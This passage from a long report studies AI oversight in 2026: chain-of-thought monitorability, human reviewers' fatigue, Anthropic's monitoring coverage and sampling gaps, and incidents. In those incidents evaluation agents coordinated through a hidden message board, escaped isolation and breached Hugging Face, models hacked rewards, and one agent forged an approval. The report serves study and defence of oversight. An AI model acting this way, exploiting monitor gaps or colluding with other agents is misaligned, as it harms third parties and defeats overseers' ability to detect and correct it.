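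Outside monitors may have even less to read. OpenAI gives customers summaries rather than the raw reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated security tasks. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

### Accidental grading of the reasoning

Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. Shah and colleagues warned that a model may learn to hide misconduct if the grader, the model that assigns rewards in training, can see its chain of thought. To avoid this, OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning, but in 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had graded reasoning in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4,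 and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the problem through a new automated search of past training runs. It saw no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI let Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, review a draft of its analysis of what happened after it accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis, which relied on two findings. Graders gave similar rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

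Redwood's main reservation is about rare but important remarks. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader gave a lower reward each time. This would affect only 15 in every million training attempts, too few to noticeably change the grader's average rewards. But the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish, and its monitorability score might not change, because the tests measure other things.

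Training runs are so large that even weak pressure on the reasoning could matter. Redwood's reviewer estimates that OpenAI's data cannot rule out that the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. If the run used about ten trillion tokens, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI showed that comparable or larger amounts of such training had little effect on several other properties of reasoning, but the effect on remarks about bad intentions might be different.

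The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. He estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress signs of dangerous goals or similar matters. Even if it had, he expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do damage. The larger loss would be evidence about the models' motives, which a company needs to decide how closely to watch them.

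Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

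Preventing these errors would not be enough to preserve monitorability. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. Rewards for a cleaner final answer can also change the reasoning before it. And companies have a commercial reason to reward short reasoning, since every token takes computing time.

All these changes happen to the agent, so the company can keep the same monitor, instructions and full access to the record and still catch less after an upgrade. The new agent writes less of what the monitor needs. In the rating formula from the oversight games, training can reduce the overseer's head start without changing either model's general ability.

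### Restoring monitorability by training

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to reverse the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that reveals which output will follow. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with its own output. The reward for each pair is

*[ln P(output given its own reasoning) − ln (average P(output given each chain))] / output length*

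where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the reasoning has added nothing to what the prompt already showed.

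The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning chains. It doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor misses. A model could still earn the reward by inventing a private code, in which a harmless phrase always comes before a certain kind of output. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning.

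They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to produce shorter reasoning, which lowered the reasoning's average score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept about 73% of the savings. A monitor probably needs some of the text that the developer hoped to cut.

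A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning detected 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% after it, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The repaired model also cheated much less, in 27% of cases instead of 86%, but the monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty against private codes, detection reached 54.5%, but the false-alarm rate rose to about 20%.

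The method therefore gives developers a possible remedy for lost information, but it aims only to avoid increasing a model's control over its reasoning, not to reduce the kind of control OpenAI found in Astra. In the experiment with shortened reasoning, the model's control over its chain of thought did not rise meaningfully. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to hide things.

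### Probes

Probes could help when an agent writes little or nothing. To build one, a developer runs the agent on examples labelled harmful or harmless, records its activations, and finds weights for them that separate the two groups. At each later step, the probe computes the weighted sum of the activations and flags the step if the sum is too high. This takes very little computation, and the probe doesn't have to follow the agent's argument because it uses distinctions the stronger model has already made internally. Tan and colleagues' detector for repeated factual errors, described earlier, used activations in this way.

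OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning, though none of the three monitors it compared for Astra used activations. Anwar and colleagues found that their training made unsafe behaviour easier to predict from both activations and reasoning on three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it also means that the usefulness of a probe, like that of the chain of thought, depends on how the developer trained the agent.

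A probe also needs labelled examples, and somebody has to recognise the misconduct to label it. If all the examples show an agent tampering with tests, the probe may learn to recognise work on tests rather than the intention to cheat, and might then miss a back door in the login code. The developer must fit a new probe for every new agent, because a probe's weights have no fixed meaning in a different network. Each probe must also be checked on kinds of misconduct absent from the examples.

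## Studies of people who review flagged cases

Somebody has to examine each flag from a monitor or probe to confirm it, and reviewers miss some harmful changes. The case for the weaker overseer tends to treat this step as nearly certain to succeed. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful changes and reviewers recognise 70% of those. The company then catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, or about three of the coding agent's five harmful changes a day. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 70%. If monitors read 90% of activity and the company responds in time to 90% of confirmed cases, as in the earlier calculation, reviewers' mistakes reduce the share of harmful acts it stops from 65% to 45%.

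Reviewers can also reject harmless changes. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the day's 50 false flags, they reject two or three, about as many as the harmful changes they catch.

### Rare targets

Most of what psychologists know about how people find rare things comes from outside AI. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people screen images of artificial baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same *low-prevalence effect* in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

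Training does not remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

People who expect to find nothing may miss targets because they give up sooner or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the demand for more evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Telling people after every trial whether they were right often makes the effect stronger, presumably because it confirms how rare the targets are. An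 auditor who repeatedly closes false flags, and learns each time that the change was harmless, is in a similar position.

A monitor helps reviewers because harmful changes are more common among the changes it flags than in the work as a whole. In the coding example, they make up 0.1% of all changes but about 7% of flagged ones. At the most lenient threshold in the earlier table, however, only one flag in 1,100 is real, which is rarer than cancer in breast screening. Fitting the threshold to the audit budget therefore also keeps real cases common enough that reviewers still expect them. But even 7% is low by the standards of these experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

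These miss rates do not transfer directly to code review, because the participants were looking at pictures, usually briefly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people took about three seconds to decide that a picture held no target. An auditor can spend half an hour on a code change, run it and ask a colleague. The habit of expecting to find nothing could still carry over.

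### Permission requests and alert fatigue

Staff in hospitals and in security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for break-ins, have a related problem called *alert fatigue*. When most of the warnings they receive are harmless, they stop looking closely at any of them. Coding agents create similar conditions when they ask a person for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

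Careful reviewers would also approve most commands, since most are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier Anthropic had built to take over these decisions blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other requests.

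The testers would have added little even as a second check on the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, when they would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have looked harmless to people too, so a monitor's misses can also be correlated with those of its human auditors.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve from the start. More importantly, a permission request interrupts somebody who is busy with something else, whereas an auditor knows that a monitor flagged the case. Auditors should therefore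 do better than the testers. If they did no better, the 56% in the example would fall to 11%.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code may still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit their agents' actions.

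Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but based on these results, a company has little reason to think that warning its reviewers will be enough.

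### Reviewing code with an AI critic

Attentive people also overlook faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained at OpenAI to point out problems in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still found far more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

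In another test, which used bugs people had already found in code written by ChatGPT, some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. So the contractors mainly helped by removing false claims. That is valuable when false flags take up most of an audit budget, but it does not find the cases the AI missed.

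OpenAI also ran a critic over ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, people who read its claim agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic both selected the cases and explained them, as a monitor does, so the comparison does not show how much the selection and the explanation each helped.

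This is direct evidence about people overseeing AI work, though it is two years old and concerns short pieces of code. Today's agents change many files at once, and 55% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said large or multi-file changes were difficult to review. The code's author was also not trying to hide anything. A critic that might side with the agent could be useless, just as the single adviser did not help human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

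### Review capacity at one company

How closely people read also depends on how much they have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

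| Share of pull requests that received | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' capacity for close reading seems to have stayed the same as the work grew. Some who approved without comment may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but it would be surprising if they had all found time to do that for roughly twice as many pull requests.

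The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but is weaker evidence about sabotage, because developers would not reverse a change over a flaw they had not found. The company had also adopted AI unusually early and set no limit on spending for AI tools, so results may differ at other firms.

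Ordinary code review covers nearly everything, but an audit team can take fewer cases and give each one more time and thought. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that staff at Anthropic read roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week. Reviewers who see so few cases depend heavily on the monitor to flag the right ones.

### Anchoring on the agent's explanation

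*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The analysis comes from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. One danger the researchers identify is "rationale-anchored review". The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then confirms that the two match instead of judging the code independently. The researchers argue that this happens to careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

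If they are right, the explanation leads reviewers to check whether the code repairs the payment page as promised, which is easier, and distracts them from what else the code does.

Carlucci and colleagues built their example company from public documents and did not observe any reviewers, so the strength of the effect is unknown. The closest measurements are of AI readers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier became worse at recognising when an agent had overstepped its instructions when it also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. The physics monitors that accepted flawed solutions after seeing a false answer key made a similar mistake. These results don't mean that monitors should ignore an agent's chain of thought, which the agent writes to solve the task. Its explanations deserve more suspicion because it writes them to get the work accepted.

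Carlucci and colleagues also describe how a whole company can develop alert fatigue. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant more and more exceptions to restrictions, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the volume of work grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken oversight, and they affect several safeguards at once. Deleting rules that have caught nothing is especially risky when misconduct is rare, because even a good rule may go years without a true alarm.

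### Improving reviewers' performance

Most evidence on remedies comes from visual search rather than AI oversight, and much of it is discouraging. Forcing people to wait before they answer does not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither does showing them which parts of a picture they have not yet looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped was to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people after each trial whether they were right.

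Becker and colleagues tested this remedy with 102 students who looked for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. When the researchers added 50 test pictures, each followed by the correct answer, the students found more Ts in the ordinary pictures and raised hardly any more false alarms. Showing the test pictures in one batch or spreading them out made little difference. Airports already do something similar. Their software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, notifies officers when they have spotted one, and identifies officers who need more training.

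The benefit was narrow, though. When people searched for both Ts and Os, their detection of each letter improved according to how often it appeared in the test pictures. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's attention to shapes like the ones they had been tested on, but did not make them inspect more of the picture. An audit team that plants password leaks in its queue might therefore get better at noticing those leaks but not timing faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

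Planted cases are still useful because they measure how well reviewers perform. Without them, a company cannot know whether its auditors recognise 70% of harmful changes or 14%. If reviewers recognise 70 of 100 planted cases, the true rate for cases of that kind probably lies between 60% and 78%. Leike proposed a version that also tests AI assistance. Each reviewer sees either an original piece of work or a copy with a planted flaw, and is randomly assigned to work with or without an AI critic. A listener at his talk pointed out that people may learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

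If two readers' misses were independent, adding a second reader could raise the share of flagged real cases found from 70% to 91%, and the company would then catch 73% of harmful changes instead of 56%. Experiments on rare targets have produced mixed results on whether a second searcher helps. Second readers also use up the audit budget. Suppose a team can carry out 50 reviews a day and real cases are spread evenly over 50 flags. With one reader per flag, the team finds 70% of the real cases. With two readers on each of 25 flags, it finds 91% of the real cases in those flags, but only 45.5% of the total. A second reader therefore makes sense for the few flags where a miss would do the most damage, and should not see the first reader's verdict beforehand.

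Recording a judgement before reading the agent's explanation, as advised earlier for monitors, could reduce anchoring in human reviewers too. The company could also give them evidence the agent did not produce, such as tests written by someone else and logs the agent cannot alter. This advice rests on the argument by Carlucci and colleagues and on the results with AI readers, not on experiments with human auditors. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, although they may be more careful people in general.

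In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to say which item in a picture most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was there. The drawback is that people then pick an item in every picture. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

An audit has to end in a yes-or-no decision, but the company can choose the question. A reviewer who has seen 40 false flags may be inclined to answer no to "Is this change harmful?" If the question is instead "Which line could send data outside the network, and does the task require it?", the reviewer has to find the line before deciding, and a colleague has something definite to check. A monitor can supply a question like this with each flag if it reports the suspected problem and its location. But the narrower the question, the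 more the audit depends on the monitor having identified the right problem.

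## Monitoring records and incident reports from AI companies in 2026

Anthropic already has older models check the work of newer, stronger ones. In April 2026, its staff used Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, heavily for coding and research, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed that model's work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the step up from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as larger than the steps between earlier releases. Anthropic doesn't believe Mythos Preview has dangerous long-term goals, but it separately assesses whether its monitoring would catch harmful acts if the model attempted them.

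By August, Anthropic had upgraded one of its two monitors and left the other in place, while its agents had improved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, lists the newer Opus 4.8 for one monitor and Opus 4.6 still for the other. The strongest model was now an internal one called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how far models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the same document.

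### What Anthropic's monitors read

Both monitors work after the agent has acted. One reads only the agent's response, including its chain of thought. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and usually the record of earlier steps. Anthropic samples different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
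| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Requests in which common coding agents take an action | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02% |

These rates were the same in April and August. The monitor that reads prompts also rereads whatever the other one flags.

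A 25% sample of requests can cover much more than a quarter of an agent's work, because later requests include the record of earlier ones. If an agent runs a harmful command and then makes ten more requests, the monitor has eleven chances to see the command and misses it only 4% of the time. But if the command is the agent's last act, the monitor misses it 75% of the time. In August, about half of the text from agent tools reached this monitor at some point.

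At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor has only a 2% chance of seeing the command in the same eleven requests. The agent would have to make almost 350 requests for that chance to reach 50%.

### From flags to fifty cases a week

In April, the monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. Filters for common false alarms removed 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool then selected around 30 cases a week for a researcher to read. In both April and August, researchers read about 50 cases a week across both monitors. Reviewers in the earlier coding example read that many in a day.

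If this monitor read a million requests a week, it would flag 10,000, and the filters would cut those to 500. Even if people spent all 50 of their weekly reviews on these requests, they would see only a tenth of them, and the summarising tool's ranking would determine which tenth. That ranking would then matter as much as the monitor's detection rate.

Anthropic tested this stage by adding five transcripts to a day's traffic. The transcripts came from an internal exercise in which people had acted out attacks, and the pipeline surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filters for the response-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones miss.

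Tests of the monitors themselves provide better evidence. In one set of tests, the monitor that reads prompts flagged 93% of the 69 runs in which Mythos Preview succeeded at a side objective. An earlier version of the monitor, which did not reason before giving its verdict, had flagged 70%. This is direct evidence that a weaker monitor can detect a stronger model's misconduct, and that letting the monitor reason can make up for part of the capability gap. However, Mythos Preview was carrying out a test task, so the result doesn't show how well it could hide a goal of its own.

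On a hard benchmark of 20 cases, the monitors' detection rate fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the misconduct. On Anthropic's own test set, the rate was still 87% with twice as much harmless text. A METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the pipeline and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since patched. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

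The response-only monitor flagged 72% of artificial chains of thought written to show a misaligned model at work. In some of the cases it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. It is acceptable for an overseer to miss some of these cases, though they would still be evidence about the model's motives.

Since a list of flags doesn't show what the monitors missed, Anthropic's staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests, where Claude models do much of the scoring. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without using the models' scores, for example at random or by searching for particular words, and found few important misses. This is good evidence against frequent misses, but rare ones are much harder to rule out. Even if 1,000 random transcripts contained no misses, the true rate could still be about one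 in 300.

### Whether a model can find the gaps

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors do not cover some agentic work, that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict which work is not covered, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It omitted the details from the public report to keep them out of search results and future training data.

For now, Anthropic expects these gaps to act like a fixed reduction in the detection rate, because it doubts that its models know where the gaps are. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, none of them named the ones it had in mind. This is reassuring if the models were trying to answer correctly, but a model that wanted to hide what it knew might withhold a good guess. Models can also learn about a gap while working, for example from a configuration file.

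In the August report, Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to attempt serious harm many times, that many of these attempts would fall in monitored traffic, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. This argument applies to harm that the company can reverse, but not to slow sandbagging. thezvi doubts that dangerous misconduct would stand out from the misconduct Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Reviewers with alert fatigue could then dismiss a flag on something worse as another reckless shortcut.

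He also objects that Anthropic failed to notice a large problem in its own evaluations until a breach at OpenAI led it to look.

### The Hugging Face breach

Before its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI had also been monitoring the chain of thought in many of its large training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents. It mainly used its most capable models to monitor coding agents, with older models as additional monitors, so its record is only partly evidence about weak overseers. None of these monitors ran on the evaluations that led to the breach.

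OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July incident that occurred while the company was testing several models on tasks that required them to exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access, and each agent was supposed to work independently. The agents left messages for one another through an internal service for installing software, and used flaws in the same service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material that might help with their tasks. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this activity.

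The first signs had appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the new models. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders of the security response that began on 5 July didn't know about the message board. They were responding to agents' activity that had overloaded the software service. Staff blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which accidentally erased the messages. Then they restarted the evaluations.

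By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An alert from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring exposed them on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The alert was triggered by unusual credential activity, not by a model reading the agents' work.

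Many agents misbehaved over several weeks, but monitoring could not have caught any of them because no monitor read these evaluations. Repeated misconduct should help an overseer that needs to catch it only once, but only if each act has some chance of being detected.

A weak monitor would have understood much of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized". Others called the activity unethical and refused to join in. If anyone had read even one of these refusals, it could have alerted OpenAI to what the other agents were doing.

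A monitor that read each agent's activity separately would still have missed part of what happened. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. A monitor that couldn't see the message board might have accepted that permission as genuine.

### OpenAI's replay

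OpenAI later ran its current chain-of-thought monitor on the records of the incident and concluded that the monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The automated reviewer that OpenAI uses to check agents' actions in its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The replay overstates how well the monitor would perform on a new incident, because investigators had already used what they learned from this one to improve its ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour. The replay also includes alerts that automatically page researchers and security engineers, which OpenAI added only after the breach. It therefore shows that the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence to catch them, but not that the monitoring OpenAI had in July would have stopped them. A better test would use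 the same monitor on an incident that nobody had used to improve it.

The monitor's false alarm rate is also unknown. In a cybersecurity evaluation, agents are supposed to look for weaknesses and attack software, so the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. Replaying one known breach can't show how often the monitor would alert the security team over permitted work.

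OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent each other unauthorised messages. A monitor can detect such trends even when it misses many individual cases. If it consistently catches half of them, the number of flags still doubles when misconduct doubles.

The incident also suggests that a company with limited monitoring should first watch attempts at tasks its models have never solved. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. These were only 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Monitoring every attempt at them would have covered much more of the trouble than monitoring a random 22% of attempts. The model was also most likely to find and use the message board when it put a lot of effort into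 reasoning.

### Unmonitored work at Anthropic

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found the unauthorised access mentioned earlier. There were three incidents, all after an error in an outside evaluator's test environment left internet access open. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. If the three incidents were separate runs, about one run in 47,000 led to a breach.

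Sampling is a poor way to find anything this rare. Reviewing a random 1% of the transcripts would have had a 3% chance of including at least one of the three breaches, and reviewing 10% would have had a 27% chance. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk were in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's August announcement mentions sampling but doesn't give a rate.

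Sampling works much better when misconduct is common. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with models that lacked their normal safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. In ten runs, the models took unauthorised action against real targets. A reviewer who read 12 of the 122 runs at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of those ten. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project and used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved it. A company that relies on human approval therefore also has to check who gave the approval.

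Anthropic could at least investigate its cyber incidents from the transcripts. In one case, it edited the transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Across the incidents, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases, when they tried to end the task. This behavior fits Anthropic's preliminary finding of recklessness.

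In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this or rule out misconduct because the activity was not logged.

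A safeguard can also be off without anyone noticing. For nearly a year, Anthropic ran traffic from data-labelling contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. The lapse affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, although a later review of retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. These classifiers detect misuse by people rather than misconduct by models, but monitors of untrusted models can fail in the same way. A count of zero flags is reassuring only if the company knows that the monitor was running. It could check this by regularly inserting a test case that should trigger a flag.

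### Flags that people dismissed

Anthropic had more success watching for reward hacking during the training of Mythos Preview. In February, it noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments. Detecting the problem after it had started was enough in this case because Anthropic could undo the damage.

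By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them with the same system of checks, and each flagged environment needed a person's decision. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so models trained in flawed environments for longer than they should have. The automated checks missed other flaws. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs.

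These flags were on training tasks rather than an agent's actions, but the human audit failed in much the same way as reviewers did in the studies. In response, Anthropic has tightened the rules for dismissing a flag.

People can also rely too much on signs that all is well. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on yage.ai, argues that people who delegate long tasks tend to check progress scores, passing tests and the model's own summaries instead of the work itself. In its main example, the dashboard was green and nobody opened the notebook for three days.

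### Sorting the failures by cause

The causes below follow the earlier formula for protection, but "response in time" is split into delay (people learn of a problem too late) and response (they know of it but do too little).

| Failure | How the problem came to light | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| No chain-of-thought monitor on OpenAI's evaluations | Cybersecurity alert, eight days after the breach began | Coverage |
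| Warning signs at OpenAI in May did not reach the July response team | Investigation after the breach | Response |
| Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Coverage and delay |
| Unmonitored agent deleted jobs at Anthropic | The jobs disappeared | Coverage |
| Flawed training environments passed Anthropic's automated checks | Further review of its training environments | Detection |
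| Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags | Further review of its training environments | Response |
| Nobody opened the notebook for three days | Someone eventually looked | Delay |

The most serious cases resulted from gaps in what the monitors covered. Neither company attributes a breach to a monitor that read the decisive steps and judged them harmless. This is mildly encouraging for oversight by weaker models, since a company can extend coverage without making its monitors more capable. But wider coverage takes more computing power and produces more flags, and Anthropic's reviewers already see only a small selection.

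METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider collection of cases, supports the same conclusion. It includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. In five of them, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case if companies applied it.

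The conclusion depends on how cases enter such a collection. An agent that erased its traces would probably never appear in it, and neither would one whose misconduct a monitor read but misunderstood, unless the damage otherwise became visible. Incident reports are therefore much better at revealing activity that no monitor read than misconduct that a monitor read but failed to recognize. Evidence about such failures has to come mainly from planted cases and controlled tests, such as the 69 runs by Mythos Preview.

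### Changes after the incidents

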